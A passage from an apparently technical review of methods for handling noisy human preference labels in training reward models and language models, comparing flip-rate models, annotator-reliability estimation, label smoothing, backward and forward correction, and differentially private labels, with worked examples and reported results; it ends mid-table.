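The flip model and the language model each depend on the other being right. Xu and colleagues prove that, with correct flip rates and unlimited data, their loss leads to the same language model as training on clean labels. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the right weights if the language model's clean probabilities are already correct, though this proof excludes pairs with a clean probability near 0.5. Neither proof shows that both models will become correct if both start out wrong.

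The labels alone don't determine the clean probability or the flip rate. A recorded frequency of 0.74 can come from a clean probability of 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.1, or from a clean probability of 0.2 and a flip rate of 0.9. The usual assumption that most labels are correct would exclude the second explanation, but FA-DPO allows flip rates above 0.5 on some pairs.

If the flip model uses the learned margin as a feature, an early mistake could reinforce itself. Suppose the language model wrongly learns a large margin in favor of detailed answers on some topic, and annotators' labels keep contradicting it. The flip model can reduce the loss by predicting more flips on pairs with large margins. The contradicting labels then lose influence or begin to push the language model further toward detailed answers, and the margins grow.

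The initial training phase offers some protection, because it gives the language model a mostly correct starting point. On Golden HH with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy was 97–99% with this phase and 77–85% without it. But in the tests with planted flips, the flip model used only the length features. The runs that also used the margin had no planted flips, so they could not show whether the margin made predicted flip rates more or less accurate.

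### Leaving inconsistent labels out of training

Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM instead leaves out the labels that are least consistent with the model's predictions for similar responses. It requires an estimate of the overall share of wrong labels, but not an error rate for each response.

The method uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here the collections are the recorded labels and the model's current predictions. The cost of matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j is

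‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ),

where z is a fixed numerical representation of the text, r is a label, r̂ is a prediction and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. If the model gives a response and all similar ones a 90% chance of being good, a "good" label costs about 0.1 and a "bad" label costs about 2.3, apart from the distance between the texts.

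Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of them and leaves the worst matches out of the loss for that training step. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the share of labels flagged by cleanlab, the software they used to audit five datasets. Performance was best when κ was close to the true share of correct labels, so a poor estimate of the noise hurts performance.

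Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels, then compared SelectiveRM with other methods, including some that estimate a noise transition matrix. The table gives the mean squared error on unmodified test labels, which corresponds to the Brier score for binary labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
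| Nearest-neighbor estimate of the matrix | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| CSGN, which models how the errors arise | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| ILDE, the strongest competitor | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM reduced the error by 11% to 36% compared with no correction, while forward correction reduced it by 3% to 7%. SelectiveRM did only slightly better on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback than ILDE, which estimates a distribution of possible labels for each item. A version of SelectiveRM that ignored the similarity of the texts still achieved most of the improvement, with errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Leaving out labels that contradict the model therefore seems to matter more than comparing similar responses.

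Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM for noise that varies between responses, but they describe the flips they planted as having a fixed rate for each class. A single transition matrix is correct for such flips, so forward correction probably gains little because the matrix is hard to estimate or use. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how SelectiveRM performs when the error rate depends on length or difficulty.

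Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SelectiveRM, assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones. A shared length bias among annotators would violate this assumption. SelectiveRM would keep the labels that consistently favor long responses, while labels from a minority who judged the content carefully would look like errors.

Like the audit, the benchmark uses single responses labeled "good" or "bad" rather than comparisons, so its results do not carry over directly to reward models trained on pairs. Filtering would be a particular problem for close calls. Suppose every pair has a margin of 1 and there are no recording errors, so that 27% of the labels sincerely favor the worse response. If a similar filter removed the least consistent 20% of labels, only 9% of the remaining labels would do so. The reward model would then learn a margin of about 2.4 instead of 1 and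 assign a probability of 0.91 where the correct value is 0.73.

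## Estimating the reliability of each annotator

Error rates can differ between people as well as between pairs. An annotator who hurries or misunderstands the instructions may record far more wrong labels than a careful colleague. If a dataset shows who gave each label, developers can estimate each annotator's reliability, the probability that their recorded label matches the clean preference. They can then give less weight to labels from unreliable annotators. But an annotator who often disagrees with everyone else may be careless or have different preferences, and most of these methods can't distinguish these cases.

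### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where entries can be wrong and nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each observer a separate noise transition matrix. It estimates these matrices and the true answers together with expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that repeats two steps:

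1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each observer's error rates.

Suppose three annotators compare two responses that are equally likely to be better. An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses the first response, and two with a reliability of 0.6 choose the second. The votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the first response is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the second is. The first response is therefore better with probability 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, although most annotators chose the second. In the next step, this pair counts as 0.8 of a correct label for the most reliable annotator and 0.2 for each of the others.

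The model needs overlapping labels, generally at least three independent ones per item, as a shared noise matrix does. It also assumes that each item has one true answer, so sincere votes for the worse response count as errors. Annotators who get harder pairs therefore look less reliable. Even if neither made recording errors, an annotator who saw only pairs with a margin of 0.5 would score 0.62, while an equally careful one who saw only pairs with a margin of 2 would score 0.88.

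### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed a model for comparisons, known as Crowd-BT. It ranks a set of objects, such as documents or images, using comparisons from online workers of varying quality. If η is an annotator's reliability, the probability that the annotator's label favors the first object is

q = ησ(Δ) + (1−η)σ(−Δ).

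This is the flip equation with a separate flip rate, 1−η, for each annotator. The Bradley-Terry probability accounts for close calls, so an unusual choice between two similar objects lowers an annotator's estimated reliability only slightly. Annotators don't all have to label the same pairs, because all their comparisons contribute to a shared set of scores. If other annotators' comparisons put A's score far above B's, a single vote for B is evidence that the annotator who cast it is unreliable.

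A reliability of 0.5 means the labels are random. Below 0.5, the annotator reverses preferences more often than not, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the opposite choice.

### Careless and insensitive annotators

Crowd-BT describes a careless annotator. The trust model sets the probability to σ(tΔ), where t is a trust value, and so describes an insensitive annotator who errs mainly on close comparisons.

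The two models agree in three cases. Both give the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability when reliability is 1 and trust is 1, random labels when reliability is 0.5 and trust is 0, and complete reversal when reliability is 0 and trust is −1. Elsewhere, they differ most on pairs where one response is much better than the other. The table shows how often each kind of annotator chooses the better response.

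| Margin | Careless (reliability 0.8) | Insensitive (trust 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 65% |
| 2 | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 79% | 92% |
| 8 | 80% | 99% |

The choice of model also determines how strongly a misclick affects training. Suppose the annotator in either column votes for the worse response at a margin of 4. Crowd-BT treats the vote as a probable flip, so training pulls the margin down with a strength of only 0.05. The trust model has no category for careless errors, so the strength is 0.55, eleven times as much. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, it would be 0.98.

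### Annotators who reverse their labels

Both models allow two opposite explanations of the same labels, because reversing every reward can be offset by reversing every trust value, or by replacing every reliability η with 1−η. With four annotators, for example, the labels cannot show whether one is reversed or three are. The two explanations rank the responses in opposite orders, so a policy trained on the wrong one would learn to produce the worst responses. To choose between them, researchers usually assume that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones.

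*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* presents TriTrust-PBRL, a preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) method that builds this assumption into the start of training. All rewards start at zero and all trust values start equal, so the first update weights every annotator's labels equally and the majority determines which behavior gets higher rewards. Annotators who agree with the emerging rewards then gain trust. Those who consistently contradict them get negative trust, and the method reverses their labels.

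The paper tested this starting point on simulated experts with a known true reward. For comparison, it also started training from large random rewards. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction in 200 runs per group of experts.

| Simulated experts | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
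| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero makes the outcome follow the majority, even when the majority is wrong. With ten experts, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when their numbers were equal.

TriTrust-PBRL also helped simulated robots learn. In one robot-arm task, with labels from three reliable experts and one who gave reversed labels, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about 100% when trained on the true reward. A standard method that treats all experts as equally reliable stayed near zero, and one that filters suspicious labels reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller when the fourth expert answered at random.

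A reversed expert can be more useful than a random one, because flipping the labels recovers the information in them. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the average score was 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed one. It fell to 263 when a third random expert replaced the reversed one.

The paper also replaced the trust values with Crowd-BT's reliabilities, which slowed learning and lowered the final score from about 950 to 850. The simulated experts were reliable, random or completely reversed, and the two models describe identical behavior in those cases, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. The result is therefore not evidence that real annotators are insensitive rather than careless.

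The paper proves that labels determine the rewards and trust values, apart from the overall sign, scale and zero point, if chains of comparisons connect all the items and shared pairs connect all the annotators. The robot experiments don't meet the second condition because each expert labeled separate pairs. Typical language model data don't meet the first, since each response usually appears in only one comparison. A neural network can still connect responses with similar text, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

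### One step of RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Crowd-BT equation to language models. Its method, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, can modify DPO and several related training losses. It uses EM to estimate which labels are correct while training the language model.

Let s be the clean probability that the language model assigns to the recorded preference. For an annotator with reliability η, the probability that the label is correct is

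w = ηs / (ηs + (1−η)(1−s)).

Suppose an annotator has a current reliability of 0.8 and has given four labels.

| Model's probability for the recorded preference (s) | Probability that the label is correct (w) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 |

The annotator's new reliability is the average of the last column, 0.77. RE-PO also updates the language model with the loss −w log s − (1−w) log(1−s), which is lowest at s = w. For the last label, training pulls the model's probability from 0.10 toward 0.31, whereas ordinary DPO would pull it toward 1. The pull has strength w − s = 0.21, the same as in FA-DPO with a flip rate of 0.2, because both methods fit the flip equation.

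In practice, RE-PO works on small batches of labels and updates each reliability estimate gradually. The new value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch average, so the annotator in the example would move from 0.80 to 0.797.

### Tests of RE-PO

Cao and colleagues first tested whether RE-PO can recover known reliabilities. They made copies of the UltraFeedback dataset for simulated annotators, added different amounts of noise and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They measured true reliability by comparing the labels with GPT-4o's. With one annotator, the estimates closely followed the true values as the noise increased. With two, the estimate for the unmodified copy stayed stable while the estimate for the noisy copy fell, as it should. The added noise had a fixed rate for each annotator, as RE-PO assumes.

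They also trained two models on MultiPref, a set of human preference labels from 227 identified annotators. Two AI judges each compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, with a correction for length. RE-PO improved the win rate for both models under both judges.

| Language model | Judge | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 standard | 28.8% | 31.8% |
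| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 standard | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 30.2% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 36.3% | 40.4% |

These gains may not come from telling annotators apart. On two datasets without annotator names, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's, so RE-PO estimated a single reliability. It still raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. For IPO, another preference-training method, the win rate with Llama-3-8B rose from 43.6% to 48.3%. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared reliability would show how much the separate estimates add, but Cao and colleagues report no such test.

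Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training loss. RE-PO's gain also depended on the starting reliability. Mistral-7B reached 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9, and between 30.9% and 31.4% with values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99.

### Why the proof assumes a calibrated model

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimates converge to the true reliabilities from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a language model whose clean probabilities are already correct and not all 0.5. Under these assumptions, a single pair with a clean probability other than 0.5 is enough to determine an annotator's reliability. For example, if the clean probability is 0.9 and an annotator's labels on such pairs favor the first response 74% of the time, the flip equation gives a reliability of 0.8.

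But developers estimate label noise partly to learn the clean probabilities. If the model's probability is wrong, so is the estimated reliability. The table shows the result for the same annotator, whose true reliability is 0.8.

| Model's clean probability | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | 0.76 |

A model trained without a noise correction learns a probability of 0.74 and finds no errors. An overconfident model instead makes annotators look less reliable than they are. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealized and RE-PO might treat wrong labels as correct if the language model is badly misaligned at the start. They therefore begin with models that already follow instructions well, and cite the test with planted noise as evidence that approximate calibration is enough.

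Differences between annotators are easier to estimate than the overall level of reliability. As with a single flip rate, labels on close pairs determine only the product of 2η−1 and the scale of the reward. For annotators with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, 2η−1 is 0.8 and 0.4, so the more reliable annotator's labels respond twice as strongly to the margin. Reliabilities of 1 and 0.75 give the same ratio and fit the labels equally well if the reward scale is 20% smaller, so labels on close pairs can't show whether the better annotator makes errors 10% of the time or never.

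The MultiPref results fit this pattern. As Cao and colleagues raised the starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99, most annotators' final estimates moved closer to 1, although according to the proof the starting value shouldn't matter. In every run, a group of annotators still had much lower estimated reliability. Slow updating may also contribute to the shift, because the starting value still has 35% of the weight (0.9¹⁰) in the estimate for an annotator who appears in only ten batches.

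### Reliability as agreement with a consensus

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use the Dawid-Skene model to prepare training data. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that for each pair, either the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator and replaces the votes on each pair with the most probable answer. It then discards the pairs it classifies as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under simple vote counting.

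RGPO also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable people vote 3 to 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.51, while a unanimous pair gets 0.88. The smaller weight slows learning, but training still pushes the model toward certainty that the winning response is better, even if 40% of people prefer the other one.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. Dropping the labels that annotators were least confident about gave only 36.1%, so RGPO does more than remove doubtful pairs. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that performed poorly on HelpSteer2, a dataset with several ratings per answer. On that dataset, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 28.6% to 40.3%. A few results got slightly worse, such as Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO, which fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard,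 a benchmark of difficult questions.

RGPO and RE-PO give very different reliability estimates for the same 227 MultiPref annotators. Most of RE-PO's estimates are close to 1, while RGPO's average 0.65 and mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8. Much of the gap could come from what each method counts as an error. RGPO averages an annotator's accuracy over the three possible answers. An annotator who is right 85% of the time when one response is better, but never records a tie, would score (0.85 + 0.85 + 0) / 3 = 0.57. Sincere votes against the consensus lower the score further. RE-PO does not penalize annotators for disagreeing on close pairs, and its language model may also have memorized some wrong labels, which would make annotators look more reliable.

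Huang and colleagues' model uses the same error rates for an annotator's easy and hard comparisons, so careful people with hard comparisons will tend to score lower. This contradicts the claim by Huang and colleagues that the scores do not unfairly penalize annotators who receive many ambiguous pairs. Small samples are another problem, as they traced most scores below 0.4 to people who had labeled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the record instead, and one position may combine the work of several people.

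### Differences in the use of a rating scale

Some differences between annotators are neither errors nor disagreements about which response is better. When people rate answers from 0 to 100, one may rarely go below 60 while another uses the whole scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such habits after the reward model has finished training. The method models a person's rating as

rating = a × reward + b + random error,

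where the slope a describes how much the person stretches the scale and the offset b describes how generous the person is.

Few people give enough ratings to estimate both numbers accurately, so PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) moves each estimate toward the average of all raters. The individual estimate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the variance caused by having only a few ratings. For offsets in PRISM, whose raters come from 75 countries, Raj estimates τ² at about 116 and the variance of a single rating at about 552. With n ratings, V is about 552/n. If someone's ratings are on average 20 points higher than other people's for the same rewards, PEBS estimates an offset of 11 points above average after 6 ratings and 17 points after 30.

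On PRISM, PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%), compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. The improvement was 5.9% on conversations not used in the fit. PEBS needed at least five ratings per person to outperform the shared slope and offset.

Most of this gain doesn't carry over to comparisons, because it comes from correcting offsets. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error on PRISM by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. An offset adds the same amount to the scores of both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the same person compares them. A positive slope never changes which response has the higher score, so the share of pairs the model ranks correctly was 68.34% with and without PEBS. The slope can still improve the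 predicted probabilities. Raj reports that the average log-loss on pairs fell by 5.7%, but the median hardly changed, and most of the gain came from a minority of raters.

PEBS failed badly in one test across different base models. The test used HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, as if they were five people. With reward models trained on coherence ratings, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models gave nearly the same score to every answer, though Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failure. With reward models trained on verbosity ratings, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% to 43% for all four base models tested but increased the error on verbosity by 33% to 84%. With real raters on PRISM and PluriHarms,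 PEBS reduced the error for all three reward models tested, including a smaller Llama model.

In a small reinforcement learning test, Raj trained Qwen-2.5-7B on PRISM with a separate reward model. Quality collapsed with the uncorrected reward as the language model moved away from its starting point. It did not collapse with PEBS, and a judge scored the results 2.16 points higher. The test used only one language model and one reward model. Rescaling a reward also changes its strength relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so a stronger penalty might have had a similar effect.

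PEBS also made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 PRISM raters (28%), which the average results don't show. It moves the estimates for people with few ratings closest to the average, which is the wrong direction for someone who really does rate unusually. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when their judgments matter for a decision. Demographic groups would be a poor substitute for individual estimates, because age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences in slope and offset.

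### Error or minority view

A low reliability score shows that a person's labels often contradict the learned reward. Suppose most annotators prefer short answers and a few prefer detailed ones. Half of the pairs differ in length and the other half in accuracy, which everyone values, and every pair has a reward margin of 2. An annotator who likes detail agrees with the majority's choice on 12% of the length pairs and 88% of the accuracy pairs, or 50% overall. If the reward follows the majority, Crowd-BT estimates this person's reliability at 0.5, treats their labels as random and ignores them, even though the person has consistent preferences and made no recording errors.

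Assigning an annotator negative trust can be worse than ignoring their votes. If every pair differs in length, the same annotator gets a trust value of −1, and each of their votes for a detailed answer counts as evidence for the short one. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* warns that reversing labels is appropriate only when annotators share an objective, because otherwise it can override the valid preferences of a minority.

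Asking an annotator the same questions twice helps separate these cases. Suppose two annotators each agree with the majority on 70% of pairs. The first shares the majority's preferences but reverses 30% of the labels at random. The second makes no recording errors but sincerely disagrees on 30% of the pairs. If they answer the same questions again, the first annotator repeats the original answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the second always does.

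If a person's preference stays the same and the two errors are independent, the flip rate follows from d, the share of repeated questions on which the answer changes:

ε = ½(1 − √(1−2d)).

An annotator who changes 18% of their answers when questions are repeated has a flip rate of 10%. With 100 repeated questions, the standard error of the flip rate is about 2.4 percentage points. This is the same formula that converts Cohen's kappa into a flip rate, but here both labels come from one person, so differences of opinion between people don't count as error.

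Repeated questions can also show how often people's preferences differ. Suppose every annotator has a flip rate of 10%, and two annotators disagree on 34% of pairs. If v is the share of pairs on which their clean preferences differ, their labels disagree with probability 0.82v + 0.18(1−v). Setting this equal to 0.34 gives v = 0.25. The two annotators prefer different answers on a quarter of the pairs, and recording errors raise their disagreement rate to 34%.

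Real answers are less stable than these calculations assume. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. The paper classified 25 cases as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, someone gave a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These categories depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and the selection excluded stable answers, so the counts do not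 show how common each type is in the whole dataset.

On close or unfamiliar questions, annotators may form a new preference each time and change many answers without ever misclicking. The formula would count those changes as flips. Memory can cause the opposite problem, because annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it even if it was a mistake. Repeating questions where one response is clearly better, after a delay, would reduce both problems, but the results would then describe errors only on easy pairs.

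Removing inconsistent annotators can change both the noise in a dataset and the values it reflects. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-average inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the others. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms interprets this as evidence that inconsistency favors permissive judgments. But consistent annotators aren't necessarily careful, since someone who gives every prompt 100 points would be perfectly consistent. PluriHarms leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

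Repeated questions also can't reveal an error that someone makes every time. One annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both may answer consistently. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, although clearer instructions might remove it. The paper suggests interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether groups interpret the same question differently. It also proposes repeating only a small subset of questions to limit the cost.

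## Correcting the loss and its effect on calibration

Developers can build an estimate of the flip rate into the training loss. Forward correction, backward correction and a simpler method, label smoothing, all work for comparisons. These losses lead to different probabilities from the same labels, even with unlimited data.

### Four losses for the same labels

Let s be the model's probability for the response that the recorded label favors. With a flip rate of ε, the loss for that label can take four forms:

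| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| Plain | −log s |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | −(1−ε) log s − ε log(1−s) |
| Backward correction (rDPO) | [−(1−ε) log s + ε log(1−s)] / (1−2ε) |
| Forward correction | −log[(1−ε)s + ε(1−s)] |

Label smoothing treats the label as right with probability 1−ε and wrong with probability ε. Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) adapted backward correction to comparisons and called the result robust DPO (rDPO). The rDPO formula has the same two terms as label smoothing, but the second has the opposite sign. Forward correction uses the likelihood from the flip equation. FA-DPO does this with a flip rate for each pair, and RE-PO does it with one for each annotator. All four losses can train a separate reward model as well as a language model.

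Take a pair with p = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, so that 74% of the recorded labels favor the first response. With unlimited data, the losses reach their minima at these values:

| Loss | Probability of the first response | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| Backward correction | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Forward correction | 0.90 | 2.20 |

A model trained with the uncorrected loss learns to predict the preference frequency in the recorded labels, including the labeling errors. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for DPO, where the optimum is p + (1−2p)ε, the flip equation rearranged.

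Label smoothing moves the probability further from the clean value. The recorded labels already contain the flips, and smoothing applies the flip equation again at the same rate, so the smoothed loss is minimized at 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644.

With backward correction, the average loss is −0.9 log s − 0.1 log(1−s), where s is now the probability of the first response. This equals the loss on clean labels, so its minimum is at s = 0.9. Forward correction reaches its minimum where 0.2 + 0.6s = 0.74, which also gives s = 0.9.

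Chowdhury and colleagues object that the forward loss is biased, because its average over the label flips differs from the clean loss. In the example, the forward loss at s = 0.9 averages 0.57, while the clean loss is 0.33. But both have their minimum at 0.9, so this bias doesn't harm calibration when data are plentiful. By contrast, the label smoothing loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues derive as an upper bound on the forward loss, has its minimum at a different value of s.

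*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* instead gives different weights to labels for and against the first response. To turn 0.74 into 0.9, labels for the first response need about 3.2 times the weight of labels against it. For a pair with p = 0.6, the right ratio is only 1.2. Because the right weights depend on the clean probability, the method has to learn them. The paper proves that this can work under idealized conditions with a second, clean set of labels. In practice, it replaces the clean labels by requiring predictions to stay consistent when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. Consistency alone does not show which probability is right.

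### Why smoothing can help on finite data

With unlimited data, label smoothing is the worst of the four losses. But real datasets usually have one label per pair, and a large network can memorize many of those labels. The next table shows how strongly each loss pulls the margin toward the recorded label when ε = 0.2. A negative number means that training pushes the margin away from that label.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | Plain | Smoothing | Backward | Forward |
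|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Once a network agrees with almost all its training labels, it can still lower the plain loss by becoming more confident, as happened with the image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied. In a presentation on a variant of DPO, Google DeepMind researchers note that the DPO objective forces the reward gap toward infinity. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for two losses that use graded preferences such as "slightly better". If the model can order every training example correctly, these losses have unbounded solutions unless developers penalize large values.

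Label smoothing prevents confidence from growing this way. Its gradient reaches zero at s = 0.8 and reverses above that, so a memorized label ends up with a probability of 0.8. That is a reasonable confidence in a label without other information about the pair, because 80% of recorded labels match their clean preferences.

Forward correction does not have this protection. Its pull is weak at high confidence but never becomes negative, so the model's confidence in memorized labels still drifts toward certainty. Backward correction is more prone to this drift because it adds a constant ε/(1−2ε), or 0.33 in the example, to the plain loss's pull. Training therefore keeps pushing the model toward the recorded label, however confident it already is.

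Whether smoothing improves calibration therefore depends on how much the network memorizes. Smoothing makes the network underconfident if it has learned a general pattern from many similar pairs, but offsets some of its overconfidence if it has memorized individual labels. Early stopping or a penalty on large margins can also limit memorization, without adding more label noise.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that smoothing helped in one setup and hurt in another. They trained models to write positive movie reviews from comparisons in which 40% of the labels were flipped. When a separate reward model guided reinforcement learning, the average sentiment score was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with backward correction. With DPO, the corresponding scores were 0.88, 0.83 and 0.99. Training on clean labels gave 0.99 in both setups. These scores rate the reviews the models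 wrote, so they don't measure whether the corrected probabilities were calibrated.

Smoothing can also vary from pair to pair. Afsharrad and colleagues describe an existing method that sets the target probability from the annotator's stated strength of preference, for example 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". They criticize these numbers as arbitrary and instead learn the boundaries between the grades from data.

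### Flip rates near one half

As the flip rate ε approaches 0.5, backward correction divides by a number close to zero. At a margin of 2.2, flips make the corrected loss on a single pair vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 at ε = 0.2, 5.4 at ε = 0.4 and 10.9 at ε = 0.45. The clean loss it estimates averages 0.33 if the margin is correct. The gradient from a small training batch can therefore point in the wrong direction.

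Leaving out the division keeps the loss's variance bounded and doesn't move its minimum. But it also shrinks the useful signal, so it doesn't make the labels more informative. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's estimation error grows in proportion to 1/(1−2ε), under assumptions that include a known flip rate and responses that cover the relevant features well. Reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels takes about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

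This drawback comes mainly from the labels, not the choice of correction. The clearest evidence is from privacy research, where developers flip labels on purpose.

### Label privacy, where the flip rate is known

Annotators may not want a company to know which answer they preferred on a sensitive topic. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2024) protects them with randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Before a label reaches the developer, a random process keeps it with probability σ(b) and flips it otherwise. Here b is the privacy budget, and a smaller b gives more privacy. The developer sets b, so the flip rate that the process adds doesn't have to be estimated.

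| Privacy budget | Flip rate | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | about 5 times |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | about 17 times |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | about 400 times |

The last column follows from the same 1/(1−2ε)² factor as for rDPO. In the privacy study, Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any estimator that gives annotators this kind of protection. Their version of backward correction matches the bound except for a factor that depends on how large the margins can be. Forward correction therefore can't avoid the added error from very noisy labels either.

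The study's guarantee for forward correction is narrower because it requires b to exceed an upper limit on the size of the margins. If margins can reach 3, for example, the flip rate has to be below 4.7%. This requirement comes from the shape of the forward loss. With ε = 0.2, the loss's gradient with respect to the margin is largest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of one third, and it shrinks as that probability falls further. This limits the damage from flips, but a model that starts out confidently wrong also gets little correction. Backward correction has no such weak region, and its guarantee holds for every positive budget. Forward correction may still work at higher flip rates, but this proof doesn't cover them.

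The study's simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and a reward that was a weighted sum of a few features. The estimated weights came closer to the true ones as the data grew, and the error was larger with randomized labels than with the original ones. The study did not check calibration directly, but the weights set the scale of the reward, so an error in their overall size is also an error in confidence.

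Knowing the flip rate added by the privacy process does not reveal how often annotators make mistakes. Suppose they flip 10% of labels by mistake and the privacy process then flips 26.9%. The total flip rate is 0.1 + 0.269 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.269 = 31.5%. Correcting for the 26.9% recovers the labels as the annotators entered them, including the 10% that are wrong.

### The cost of a wrong flip rate

Outside privacy research, developers have to estimate ε, and both corrections are sensitive to the estimate. With unlimited data, both give a probability of (q − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂), where q is the recorded frequency and ε̂ is the assumed flip rate. The table shows this probability for q = 0.74 and a true flip rate of 0.2. The last column gives the increase in log-loss on clean labels relative to the correct probability of 0.9.

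| Assumed flip rate | Reported probability | Extra log-loss on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.081 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.037 |
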